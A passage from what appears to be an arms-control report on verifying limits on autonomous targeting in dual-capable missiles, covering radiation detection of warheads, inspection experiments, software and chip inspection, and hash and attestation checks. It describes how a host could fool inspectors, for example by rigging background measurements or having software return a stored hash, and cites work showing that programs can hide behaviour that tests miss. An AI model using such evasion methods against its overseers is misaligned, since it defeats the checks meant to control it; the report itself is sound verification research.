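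The hand-held detector in the study has an area of 0.02 square metres and registers 5% of the neutrons that reach it. In one minute at 10 metres, it would record about 19 neutrons from the warhead and 3 from the background. The background count varies randomly by roughly its square root, about 1.7, so 19 extra counts would be unlikely to occur by chance. If the inspector wants the signal to exceed five times that variation, or about 8.7 counts, the detector can be used up to about 15 metres away. A larger detector weighing around 100 kilograms could do the same at 40 metres.

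At a distance of 1 metre from the model warhead with a uranium core and a tungsten tamper, the hand-held detector would record about one neutron from the warhead every seven minutes, and 21 from the background in the same time. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues deliberately made this model hard to detect. They doubted that either superpower had such a warhead in 1990, but accepted that one could probably be designed.

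They also call their ranges theoretical maxima, because an inspector may not know the neutron background well. It can be several times higher at high altitude or near the poles, and up to a hundred times higher near a nuclear reactor.

### Hiding a warhead

To hide the model plutonium warhead from a hand-held detector that counts for one minute at 1 metre, a state would need to surround it with a neutron-absorbing blanket of lithium hydride 20 centimetres thick and weighing at least 300 kilograms. Hiding the gamma rays from a depleted-uranium tamper equally well would take 600 to 1,200 kilograms of tungsten. Few missiles could carry the extra weight and still perform as intended. But the state could remove the warhead before the inspection and keep it in a shielded room. It could also purify the plutonium, which by the study's estimate would cost one to several million dollars per warhead.

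For a stronger test, inspectors could X-ray the missile to look for a dense core or the shielding around one. They could also fire neutrons at it and look for the resulting fissions in uranium or plutonium, which would reveal even the hardest to detect of the four models from several metres away. Both methods have hazards and other drawbacks that passive detection avoids. An X-ray requires access to both sides of the missile and can show far more of its design than the host wants to reveal.

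X-rays are nonetheless well suited to dual-capable missiles. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues suggest that the host could supply one nuclear and one conventional example for inspectors to compare with other missiles. They reproduce 1988 results from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, in which sea-launched cruise missiles with conventional and simulated nuclear warheads absorbed radiation differently along their length. The Livermore work did not examine whether a state planning to cheat could make the two versions look more alike.

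### A warhead on the Black Sea

On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested radiation detectors on a real warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. Their hosts told them that one launch tube held a nuclear-armed SS-N-12 cruise missile and that the ship carried no other nuclear weapons. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues used a portable germanium detector that could precisely measure the energy of each gamma ray (*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, 1990).

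They placed the detector on the tube directly above the warhead for a total of about 24 minutes, on an empty tube next to it for 10 minutes, and on the deck at two points about 30 metres away. The detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 on the empty tube and 11 on the deck. The energies of the gamma rays recorded above the warhead matched those emitted by uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

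An inspector could have relied on the total count only within 2 to 5 metres, because the background radiation on the ship seemed to vary by a factor of two over 30 metres. In an even background, the detector could have noticed the extra radiation 13 to 20 metres away. The characteristic energies were better evidence, because ordinary materials contain hardly any uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues estimated that a ten-minute measurement could have identified both isotopes about 4 metres above the warhead. To the side of the launch tube, the range for uranium-235 fell to 1.5 metres.

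They also asked whether the measurements had exposed the warhead's design. Many designs, with anything from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, fitted the data, and they concluded that a short measurement from a few fixed positions could not reveal sensitive details. However, a trace of uranium-232 showed that the Soviet Union had enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel, and the plutonium appeared to be slightly purer than the usual American grade.

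Soviet scientists measured neutrons from the air on the same day. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes how two helicopters flew past the *Slava*, one about 30 metres away and the other nearly 80. Each carried a large neutron detector, and the scientists divided the ship into ten zones. From 30 metres, the zone with the warhead gave 6.9 counts a second above background, well over the detection threshold of 2.5. From the greater distance it gave 2.9, barely above the threshold of 2.7.

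The experiment showed that ordinary instruments could detect an unshielded plutonium warhead through a launch tube. The scientists knew where the warhead was and nobody had tried to conceal it, so the experiment did not test whether inspectors could find a hidden one.

### Neutron checks under three treaties

The INF Treaty was the first to use radiation detectors in routine missile inspections, to check that SS-25 canisters did not conceal banned SS-20s. An SS-25 had one nuclear warhead and an SS-20 had three. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of a history of the INF inspections, describes how American inspectors visited one SS-25 base and one SS-20 base in the summer of 1989 and measured the neutrons coming from the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on site, which became the benchmarks for later inspections.

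If a later reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the inspectors accepted that the missile was not banned. If it differed by more, the host had to open the canister. Three similar warheads would emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so a 50% tolerance probably left enough room for differences in equipment and background. During each inspection, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings had shown, so a state that had found a way to fake the neutron reading would still have risked exposure.

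This was an important precedent. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that it was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components. But both missiles carried nuclear warheads, so the inspectors were distinguishing a missile with one warhead from a missile with three, and never had to decide whether a missile was nuclear or conventional.

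Inspectors under START I and New START used the equipment for something closer to that. According to Sandia National Laboratories, which designed the original detectors for the INF Treaty, they used it to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. Such an object might sit beside the warheads at the front of a missile, and it did not count towards the treaty limit if it was not a warhead.

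START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission agreed on two helium-3 neutron detectors with a counting time of about 150 seconds. The host also had to trust the inspectors' equipment. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex to START's inspection protocol, required the inspecting side to hand over examples of its instruments for the other side to buy or examine. When Sandia later built replacements, Russia inspected them for 30 days before approving their use.

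These checks could reveal plutonium but not a weapon made only of uranium, because the treaties relied on neutrons alone. This was perhaps tolerable between two countries that each believed the other's warheads contained plutonium. The gap would matter more in a treaty that let a state escape a restriction by passing the test.

### The Menzingen experiment

In March 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) staged an inspection at a former air-defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland, to test how inspectors could confirm that a military site had no nuclear weapons (Podvig, 2023, *Menzingen Verification Experiment*). Swiss scientists put a neutron source, californium-252, in a container in one bunker and 800 grams of depleted uranium in a container in another. Containers in two more bunkers were empty, and no real warhead was involved. The inspectors had to tell the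 containers apart without opening them.

*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) reports the counts. An anomaly was a reading above a threshold that the teams had derived from the background.

| What the container held | Radiation measured | Counts | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californium-252 | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 | Anomaly, correctly |
| Nothing | Neutrons | 45 | 28 | Anomaly, wrongly |
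| Depleted uranium | Gamma rays in the uranium range | 1,744 | 52 | Anomaly, correctly |
| Nothing | Gamma rays in the plutonium range, above background | 130 | 146 | No anomaly, but close |

The inspectors easily detected both sources, but the empty containers produced a false alarm. The inspectors could not move the containers, so they measured the neutron background outside the bunkers and set the threshold four standard deviations above it. A threshold of 28 implies a background of about 13 or 14 counts, because 13.5 + 4 × √13.5 is about 28. After the experiment, with the sources gone, the scientists measured only 1.5 counts inside the empty bunker. They concluded that neutrons from the californium next door had leaked in and caused the false alarm.

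The near miss with gamma rays probably had a similar cause. The inspectors had pointed the detector at a wall to measure the background and at the doors to measure the container. The background differed by only about 7% between the two directions, but that was almost enough to produce a second false alarm.

Lepowsky and colleagues point out that a host could deliberately exploit the same weakness by hiding a radioactive source nearby while the inspectors measured the background. If this raised the background from 14 counts to 100, for example, the threshold would rise to 140. The host could then remove the source, and a container that gave 100 counts would pass.

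To check for shielding during the gamma-ray test, the inspectors placed a known source behind the container and measured how much of its radiation came through. If the container absorbed too much, the device reported the result as inconclusive. Lepowsky and colleagues suggest combining neutron measurements, to find plutonium, with gamma-ray measurements, to find uranium.

At a missile base, a conventional missile in a shelter next to a nuclear one might give a false alarm for the same reason as the empty bunker, and the host could reasonably object to moving missiles to get a clean background. Measuring outdoors, as START inspectors usually did, would avoid much of this difficulty.

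### Measuring without revealing

The host may worry that a detailed measurement will reveal its warhead design. An information barrier is meant to prevent this by enclosing the detector in a system that analyses the data and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. In 1990, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues suggested a detector that would record gamma rays only in a few narrow energy bands, a simple step towards such a barrier. The gamma-ray device at Menzingen saved no data, but the teams wrote its counts on worksheets, so it did not hide the measurement from the inspectors.

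Behind the barrier, a computer can use one of two kinds of test. An attribute test checks whether the object has certain properties, such as containing more than an agreed mass of plutonium with the mixture of isotopes found in weapons. In 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using a classified plutonium component. An attribute test cannot distinguish a warhead from a lump of plutonium with the same properties, so it is better at detecting nuclear material than at proving that an object is a weapon.

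A template test compares the object with a reference that both sides accept as genuine. The INF benchmark was a simple template without an information barrier, since both sides could see the readings. A template can be more specific than a list of attributes, but the parties must first agree that the reference is what the host says it is, and then store its secret measurements where neither side can tamper with them.

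In either test, the host may suspect that a box built by the inspectors contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors may suspect that a box built by the host always shows green. One solution is for the host to supply several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

Zero-knowledge checks are designed to keep secret information out of the measuring equipment altogether. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In one version, the host shines neutrons through a warhead onto a set of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead will bring the total to 1,000. If 300 neutrons should reach a detector behind a thick part of the warhead, the host loads it with 700. If the warhead is genuine, the inspectors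 see 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing about its shape. If the host has substituted an object that lets 500 neutrons through at that point, they see 1,200 on that detector.

The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A mismatch then has an even chance of showing up in each round, so a cheating host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection after five rounds. Physicists at Princeton demonstrated the method in 2016 with small cubes of steel and aluminium, not warhead components.

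These methods may be more elaborate than a rule on autonomous targeting requires. They help most when a state must prove that an object is a nuclear warhead, whereas a state claiming that its missile is conventional has no warhead design to protect and can usually permit a simpler measurement. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021), a report for the German Foreign Office edited by Göttsche and Glaser, calls verifying the absence of nuclear weapons "the most urgent and immediately useful verification task". One reason to start there is that only the last of the report's three monitoring regimes would require measuring actual warheads.

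### Combining payload and targeting

A treaty could ban autonomous targeting only on nuclear missions, or on every missile or aircraft of a type that can carry a nuclear weapon. The two rules differ only when a nuclear-capable missile or aircraft has autonomous targeting and carries a conventional payload, which the first rule allows and the second bans.

| | A human chooses the target | The system can choose the target |
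|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear payload** | Both rules allow it | Both rules forbid it |
| **Conventional payload** | Both rules allow it | The nuclear-mission rule allows it; the whole-type rule forbids it |

Under the nuclear-mission rule, an inspector can clear a missile by showing either that it is not nuclear or that it cannot target autonomously. The first is usually much easier to show. For example, a base might have 24 conventional missiles whose software can choose targets and six nuclear missiles of the same type whose software cannot. This base would comply with the rule. Inspectors could clear the 24 conventional missiles with radiation detectors, at least if they also tested for uranium and shielding. To clear the six nuclear missiles, they would have to examine the software or find other evidence of what it can do.

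After the inspectors left, the crews could break compliance by copying the targeting software from the 24 missiles to the six, or by moving nuclear warheads to some of the 24. Moving the warheads would invalidate the inspectors' finding even if nobody changed the software. A finding that a missile is conventional applies only to the payload it carries on the day of the inspection, because dual-capable missiles are designed to let their owners choose either payload.

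How quickly a state could switch to a nuclear payload depends largely on where it keeps its warheads. Podvig notes that crews can quickly load nuclear weapons stored at or near the same site as their missiles or aircraft. Vaults in the floors of aircraft shelters at some American-equipped air bases in Europe can each hold up to four B61 bombs. An inspector could correctly report that an F-35A had no nuclear weapon aboard while one lay a few metres beneath it. Requiring states to store warheads far away, one of the visible rules examined in a later section, would give more warning.

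Warheads with nuclear components that crews could insert separately would make the problem worse. Lepowsky and colleagues recall proposals in the 1980s to bring back American warheads of this kind. A missile with such a warhead could pass a radiation test while the components sat in a small container elsewhere on the base, so inspectors might have to search for quite small objects as well as measure the missiles.

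The whole-type rule avoids these problems. If none of the 30 missiles may have autonomous targeting, it does not matter which ones are nuclear or whether the crews exchange warheads overnight. The inspectors do not need radiation detectors, and the host can keep the payload secret. The inspectors can choose any missile at random, and finding autonomous targeting on it would establish a violation, whereas under the nuclear-mission rule they would also have to show that the missile was nuclear.

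The rule would put the host at a military disadvantage. A state could not let its conventional DF-26s search for ships and choose among them, even if it never intended to arm those missiles with nuclear warheads. The host might object that an opponent with a separate, purely conventional anti-ship missile would face no such limit. The rule would most disadvantage states that rely heavily on dual-capable weapons, and Acton thinks states are highly unlikely to reduce that reliance.

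The parties would also have to define what counts as a type. This is fairly simple for the DF-26, because the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but the DF-21 has separate nuclear and conventional versions. If the rule covered only the nuclear version, inspectors would again need to tell the two apart, and the host might have to let them measure the payload. If it covered both, it would restrict missiles that cannot carry a nuclear warhead. A treaty could reasonably apply the rule to any version that inspectors cannot distinguish from a nuclear-capable one, which would also give the host a reason to make its conventional missiles look different.

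The whole-type rule seems better for verification because inspectors would have to establish only whether a missile has autonomous targeting, not also whether its payload is nuclear, although targeting is the harder of the two to establish. Radiation measurements are the more mature technology, but under the nuclear-mission rule they would clear only the conventional missiles, and only until someone changed the payload.

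## Inspecting software, chips and control connections

Inspectors have to look inside a missile to find out whether it can choose its own targets. They could open only the parts that store the target data and check which other parts can send commands to those parts. This is more promising than reading all of the missile's software, which the host would almost certainly refuse to allow and which might still not give inspectors an answer.

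### Reading all the code

Mittelsteadt explains that many experts have assumed inspectors would need to see every part of a weapon, because the host could hide a targeting program in any part that stays closed. He considers full access politically unlikely because states guard military software closely.

Inspectors with full access would have a great deal of code to read, some of which the host might have written to mislead them. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code it is running, and that a determined state could disguise its purpose fairly easily. For example, a routine labelled as a wind correction might also move the aim point several kilometres whenever the missile's sensor picks up a certain radar signal, and an inspector could read every line without noticing. Lin concludes that any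 agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

The inspectors would also have to know that the code they were reading matched the missile's software. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that the missile runs. A host could show inspectors one version of the source code and install machine code compiled from another. To rule this out, the inspectors would have to watch the host compile the source code and then compare the result with the contents of the missile's memory.

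Some of the software may be a neural network. Engineers train a network on examples instead of writing its rules themselves. A training program adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs are good enough. Lin writes that these numbers contain everything the system has learned, and that a person who examines them generally cannot turn them into understandable rules. The code that runs the network is easy to read, but it consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add.

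### What a computer could check

If a computer could check the software, inspectors would not have to read it. The host could run the checking program behind an information barrier, as with warhead measurements, and show the inspectors only a yes or no.

The American mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a particular property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. His theorem concerns properties of what a program does, not how its text is written. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to AI systems.

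The proof is short enough to adapt to a missile. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program chooses its own target. Take any program A, and write a missile program T that does two things:

1. It runs A.
2. If A finishes, it picks a target from the sensor data and steers towards it.

T chooses a target only if A finishes. The checker's answer about T would therefore reveal whether A ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every possible A, so the checker cannot exist.

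This rules out a universal test, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Melo and colleagues stress that engineers can build a system from parts proven to have a property, and so know that the whole has it too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a more pessimistic paper, notes that the theorem concerns a program's inputs and outputs, not its text. A treaty could therefore restrict the text, for instance by requiring that only one short routine can change the stored target and that programmers use a language in which this is easy to confirm. Inspectors could then reject any program that broke these rules, without having to work out what it did.

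A real guidance computer has limited memory, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. Melo and colleagues note that a network whose input is L bits long has 2^L possible inputs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 80,000 bits, so the number of possible images is 2^80,000, which has more than 24,000 digits. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that testing only a sample cannot rule out hidden behaviour, because for any finite set of tests, some program will pass them all and still behave dangerously on an untested input.

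A very small program is easier to check. For example, a routine might accept or reject a new target based on only three facts: which of four sources sent it, whether the missile has launched, and whether the message has a valid authorisation code. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and an inspector could check them all in an afternoon. The code that validates the authorisation would take longer to check, but it could use a published standard that both sides already know.

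### Open and closed zones

Mittelsteadt's proposal is a way to make the inspection depend on something small. A weapon consists of subsystems, such as sensors, communications, navigation and firing, which often run their own software under a shared operating system. Inspectors would treat these subsystems separately:

1. The parties agree which functions a human must control and which subsystems carry them out.
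2. The host opens those subsystems to inspectors, who can examine their code or hardware. Mittelsteadt calls them verification zones.
3. The host keeps everything else closed, probably including the operating system. Inspectors assume that these "quarantine zones" contain AI, even if they do not.
4. Inspectors trace every route by which a command could enter a verification zone. If a command can come from a closed zone, they assume that AI could control the function.

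The assumption in step 3 lets the host keep most of its secrets. Inspectors do not need to know what a closed computer does if they can confirm that it has no way to send the relevant commands.

The host can separate the zones with an air gap, so that no wire or radio link connects them. If the zones have to communicate, the host can put a checkpoint at the boundary that accepts only certain commands from approved sources. Mittelsteadt expects that the checkpoint's code could be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand. Sending every command through one point might slow the weapon down.

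His example is an armed drone that must not use force without a human decision. The subsystem that releases the weapons becomes a verification zone, open to inspectors, while others, such as fuel management, stay closed. The inspectors first check that the release subsystem contains no AI, then trace its inputs. They can confirm that a human is in control if release commands come only from other open subsystems that contain no AI, such as a radio unit that passes on the operator's orders, but not if a closed flight computer can also send them.

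Mittelsteadt accepts that the subsystems of many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way, and that opening some of them could help hackers. He expects states to introduce the zones gradually as they build new weapons. He compares this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States was still destroying its stockpile more than twenty years after joining in 1997.

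### A checkpoint that survived an attack

Engineers have built something close to a checkpoint, for a different purpose, on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a small military helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2013, hackers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, broke into the helicopter's computers and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018).

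Boeing's engineers then reorganised the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. A separate flight computer flies the helicopter. In the new design the camera software runs in an isolated compartment, and only authorised commands can reach the flight computer.

A kernel called seL4 keeps the compartments apart. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, and this one has about 10,000 lines of code. Researchers used computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that the code does what its specification requires. They also proved that a program in one compartment cannot alter data in another unless the system's rules allow it. For one family of processors, the proofs also cover the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

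DARPA tried the software first on a small quadcopter and then on the Little Bird helicopter. In February 2017 the helicopter flew in Arizona with a safety pilot aboard while hackers attacked it with rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The hackers had seen all the code and fully controlled the camera compartment. They disabled or took over some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight.

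This is good evidence that a small, carefully checked program can confine a large, untrusted one on a real aircraft. But Boeing wanted the protection to work, and an arms control inspector has to consider that the weapon's owner may want it to fail. The owner makes or buys the processors, installs the software and holds the cryptographic keys that authorise commands. A valid authorisation code shows that the sender had the key, but the sender need not be human. If the owner secretly gave the key to an onboard targeting program, the checkpoint would accept that program's commands.

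The proofs also don't cover the whole helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that only an informal argument linked the proven kernel to the security of the complete system. The method works only for properties that follow from how the compartments connect, such as which compartments can send a command to the flight computer.

More recent work shows that the closed compartment could contain a full autonomy program. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a test by Collins Aerospace, an American defence company. Its RapidEdge software lets a group of small uncrewed aircraft plan and carry out a mission with little help from an operator. Collins ran the software unmodified in a compartment on seL4, which controlled everything going in and out. The test used a real processor but simulated the aircraft and their surveillance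 mission. Two of the RapidEdge applications had to run outside seL4 because they did not fit on a single processor core, and seL4's support for several cores was unfinished.

### Opening a cruise missile

The operator of Mittelsteadt's drone gives a separate order to release a weapon, but a cruise missile is itself the weapon and can attack without further orders after launch. For a cruise missile, inspectors therefore have to protect the stored target more than the firing command.

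This matters for one of Mittelsteadt's designs, the "centaur checkpoint", which would let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block an instruction to fire. On a drone whose operator must approve each strike, this could leave the decision to fire with a human. On a cruise missile, it would let software change the target after launch, which is the capability inspectors are trying to rule out.

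Suppose a dual-capable cruise missile can strike both ships and fixed targets on land. The host and the inspectors might divide it as follows.

| Part | What it does | Access | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target memory | Stores the target that the crew chose | Open | After launch, only an authorised command from the data link can change it |
| Data link | Receives new targets in flight | Open where it validates commands | No other part of the missile holds the key |
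| Guidance computer | Steers towards the target | Open only where it sets the aim point | It takes the target from the target memory and nowhere else |
| Seeker | Finds the target near the end of the flight | Closed | Which messages it can send, and to which parts |
| Arming circuit | Prepares the warhead to explode | Closed, except for its inputs | It arms only near the stored target |

Suppose a missile's crew loads the coordinates of an airfield, and the target memory locks at launch so that only the data link can change the target. During the inspection, the host could connect the missile's electronics to a simulator and try to change the target from every part except the data link. Each attempt should fail. The inspectors would also compare the wiring with the host's diagrams, because testing the known connections would not reveal an undeclared one.

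The arming circuit could act as a second safeguard if it armed the warhead only within an agreed distance of the stored target. A missile that flew elsewhere might still crash into something, but its warhead would not explode. A state would be especially reluctant to let inspectors open the arming circuit of a nuclear warhead, so they might see only the signals going into it.

Even with the target memory locked, a closed navigation unit could redirect the missile by reporting a false position. If it reported that the missile was 5 kilometres east of its true position, the guidance computer would steer the missile to a point 5 kilometres west of the airfield. The target memory would still contain the airfield's coordinates, and the arming circuit would have the same false position.

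One solution is to let inspectors examine a second source of position data, an inertial unit. It estimates position by measuring acceleration and rotation, and its error grows during the flight at a rate engineers can estimate. The guidance computer could reject any correction from the closed navigation unit that was larger than this expected error. Software in the closed unit could then move the point of impact by no more than that error, though on a long flight that might be enough to hit a different building.

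### Adjusting the aim or choosing a new target

The seeker is the hardest part to deal with. A target ship moves after the missile is launched, so the seeker must be able to steer the missile, and its commands must cross from a closed zone into an open one. Under Mittelsteadt's rule, the inspectors would have to assume that AI could control the missile's targeting.

The Little Bird had the same arrangement. Its camera could lock onto a spot on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter would circle that spot. "So the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself," Cofer said in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). Isolation stopped the camera software from tampering with other programs but not from sending them false data, so the mission software had to check whether the data were plausible.

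For a missile, checking that the data are plausible may not be enough to rule out autonomous targeting. Suppose the crew selects an aircraft carrier and the seeker reports a ship 3 degrees to the left. The seeker is only refining the aim if that ship is the carrier, but if it is a destroyer and the missile steers to attack it, the missile has switched targets. The message could be identical in both cases, so a checkpoint that reads only the message cannot distinguish them.

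It could still limit how far the seeker can move the aim point. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that examines each output of an AI model and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. A missile's checkpoint could similarly ignore any correction that would take the aim point more than a distance r from the position that a human gave it. For a moving ship, r would have to be at least:

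r = v × t

Here v is the ship's top speed and t is the time since a human last supplied its position. A ship with a top speed of 30 knots (about 56 kilometres an hour) could be 28 kilometres away after half an hour. The seeker could choose a target anywhere in an area of πr², which the table gives for three invented cases.

| Target | Time since a human gave its position | r | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
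| Fixed building | Any | 0.1 km | 0.03 km² |
| Ship | 5 minutes | 4.6 km | 67 km² |
| Ship | 30 minutes | 28 km | About 2,400 km² |

The limit works well for a building, although a 100-metre-radius circle on an airfield might contain several parked aircraft. It works badly for a ship that the crew located half an hour earlier, because 2,400 square kilometres of busy sea could contain dozens of other ships. Updates from an operator would shrink the circle, but an enemy may jam the data link.

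A treaty could allow the seeker to choose freely inside a circle of an agreed size. Inspectors could check compliance by examining only the checkpoint. But a missile that chose between two ships 3 kilometres apart might comply, even though it would have autonomous targeting as this report defines it.

To enforce a stricter rule, inspectors would have to know how the seeker picks an object to follow. The host might agree to let them examine the routine that locks onto the crew's target and show that it never switches to another. But seekers can lose sight of their targets, for example behind smoke or decoys. The software then has to search the scene and pick the object that looks most like the lost target, which is very close to choosing a target.

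### Certifying a neural network

If the seeker recognises ships with a neural network, inspectors cannot yet rely on examining the network itself. Fujimoto and Benz pointed out that interpretability, the study of how networks reach their outputs, is still too immature for this. The two governments would also have to agree on what to share, which could include the network's parameters, code, training data and logs.

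Formal verification, the method used to verify seL4, aims to prove that a neural network will behave in a certain way for a whole range of inputs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest between programs that attempt this, and call the verification of neural networks an open problem despite years of effort.

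A typical task in the contest gives the competing program one image that a network has classified, such as a handwritten digit, and a limit on how much each pixel may change. The program must either prove that no change within the limit would alter the network's answer or find one that does. Each task has a deadline, and no set of related tasks may take more than six hours in total. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. Seven teams completed the 2025 contest. One team's program includes a method that handles larger networks better, but it can give only a probability that the result is correct.

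For a missile, a proof of this kind would show that slight changes to one picture of a carrier do not make the network mistake it for something else. It would not cover the same carrier from another angle, in rain or next to a tanker. A proof that covered every scene would need a mathematical description of which pixel patterns count as the ship the crew meant, and nobody knows how to write one.

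Neither interpretability methods nor formal verification can currently certify that a neural network would never choose its own target. Even if the network recognized ships perfectly, inspectors would not know whether the missile would stay on the ship its crew chose or pick another, because that probably depends on the ordinary code that acts on the network's output. Inspectors would therefore do better to treat the network as a closed zone and examine what the rest of the missile can do with that output.

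### Looking for AI chips

A state that refuses to show its software might let inspectors look at its hardware. Mittelsteadt suggests opening the relevant subsystem and checking for chips made specially for AI. If inspectors find none, and nothing outside the subsystem can send it commands, it is probably not under AI control. He considers this less intrusive than reading code, because nobody can see a chip's detailed design with the naked eye.

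Inspectors would look for chips that run a trained AI model, since the more powerful chips used for training stay in a laboratory or data centre. AI chips perform many calculations at once, often with less precise numbers, and keep memory close to the processor so that data arrive quickly. These features are inside the chip, so inspectors would have to rely on its markings or test it. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parties would need to agree on how to recognise an AI chip.

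In 2021 he had reason to expect this to become easier. He cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be ASICs, chips designed for one kind of task. He concluded that inspectors might soon be able to identify most AI in vehicles and weapons by its chips. He also warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones, and that more efficient software could reverse the trend.

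Those five years have passed, and at least one current military product does not fit the forecast. Cofer reported in September 2025 that most RapidEdge installations used the Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC, a chip that combines general-purpose processor cores with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Engineers can set up these circuits to process radar signals or to run a neural network, and the chip looks the same from outside either way. It is also available on an ordinary development board.

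Like the Harpy, this product line is a reason not to treat the absence of an AI chip as proof that a weapon lacks autonomous targeting. However, it is only one product line, for small aircraft, so it does not show which processors missiles contained in 2025 and 2026, and larger weapons may well use dedicated AI chips.

Mittelsteadt recommends chip inspection mainly as a first pass, to decide which systems need a closer look. Hardware inspection may be more useful for finding which parts of a missile are connected. If no wire connects the seeker to the target memory, the seeker cannot rewrite the target directly, whatever software it runs.

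Chips like the Zynq make this harder too. The seeker's image processing, the guidance program and the target memory could all be on one chip, with no wires between them for an inspector to trace. Keeping them separate would then depend on software such as seL4, or on the chip's internal design. A treaty could require the target memory to be on a separate chip with visible connections, but the host would have to redesign most existing missiles.

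## Keeping a finding valid after inspectors leave

If inspectors confirm that only an authorised command from the data link can change a cruise missile's target, their finding describes the missile as it was that day. As Altmann warned, the host could load different software soon afterwards. Mittelsteadt accepts that an inspection gives certainty only for a very short time, but he looks for remedies that would ensure any later change to the software leaves a trace. They would not stop a determined owner from making the change.

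### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns the whole Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different 64. In practice nobody can work back from the code to the text or find a second text with the same code. Inspectors could use a hash as follows:

1. They examine the agreed software and satisfy themselves that it complies.
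2. They compute its hash and take the 64 characters home.
3. On a later visit, they compute the hash again from the missile's memory.
4. If the two hashes differ, the host must explain the change and let them examine the new version.

A hash match shows that the software hasn't changed since the first inspection, but not that it was compliant then. If the inspectors missed a hidden targeting routine on their first visit, the hashes will match on every later visit with the routine still in place.

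Hashes could also save inspectors a lot of work. If 100 missiles run identical software, inspectors could spend weeks studying one copy and then only compare hashes on the others. If the inspectors relied on a small open part of the software, as in Mittelsteadt's verification zones, only that part would have to stay the same, and the host could still update the rest.

The parties would have to agree on what the hash covers. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a manual for the service's engineers, counts configuration files and data files as software if they affect what a weapon does. The hash has to exclude targets and maps, because the crew must be able to load new ones, but it has to include any settings file that determines how far the seeker may move the aim point.

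The hash of a very small file can reveal the file's contents. If a setting has only a million possible values, an inspector can hash all of them on a laptop and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it.

A state could also commit to information before it is ready to share it. Göttsche and Glaser's report includes a proposal by Sébastien Philippe in which a state hands over hashes of its full nuclear declaration and reveals the entries one at a time as trust grows. Each entry must match its hash, so the state cannot rewrite it later. A host could hash the closed parts of a missile's software in the same way. Inspectors would not know what those parts did, but if the host later opened one, they could check that it had not been changed.

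Mittelsteadt acknowledges that people have found serious flaws in hash functions that reputable bodies had endorsed, though he thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could forge a match with the best current ones. Reading the missile's memory is a bigger weakness. If the missile's own computer does the reading, a program written to deceive inspectors can store the old 64-character hash and return it whenever they request a new one.

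Inspectors could make this harder by supplying a fresh random number for the computer to hash together with the software. A stored answer would then be useless, but the program could keep a full copy of the old software in spare memory and hash that instead. To prevent this, inspectors could fill the spare memory with random data and include it in the hash. The host would then need an extra memory chip to hide the copy, and inspectors could look for one. They could also bypass the missile's computer and read the memory chip with a separate device, if both sides trusted it.

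### Attestation

In attestation, a trusted hardware component, often a small protected part of a processor, reports which software the computer loaded. When the computer starts, the component hashes the software before that software runs. An inspector sends the component a random number, and it returns the number and the hash, digitally signed with a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the one on file.

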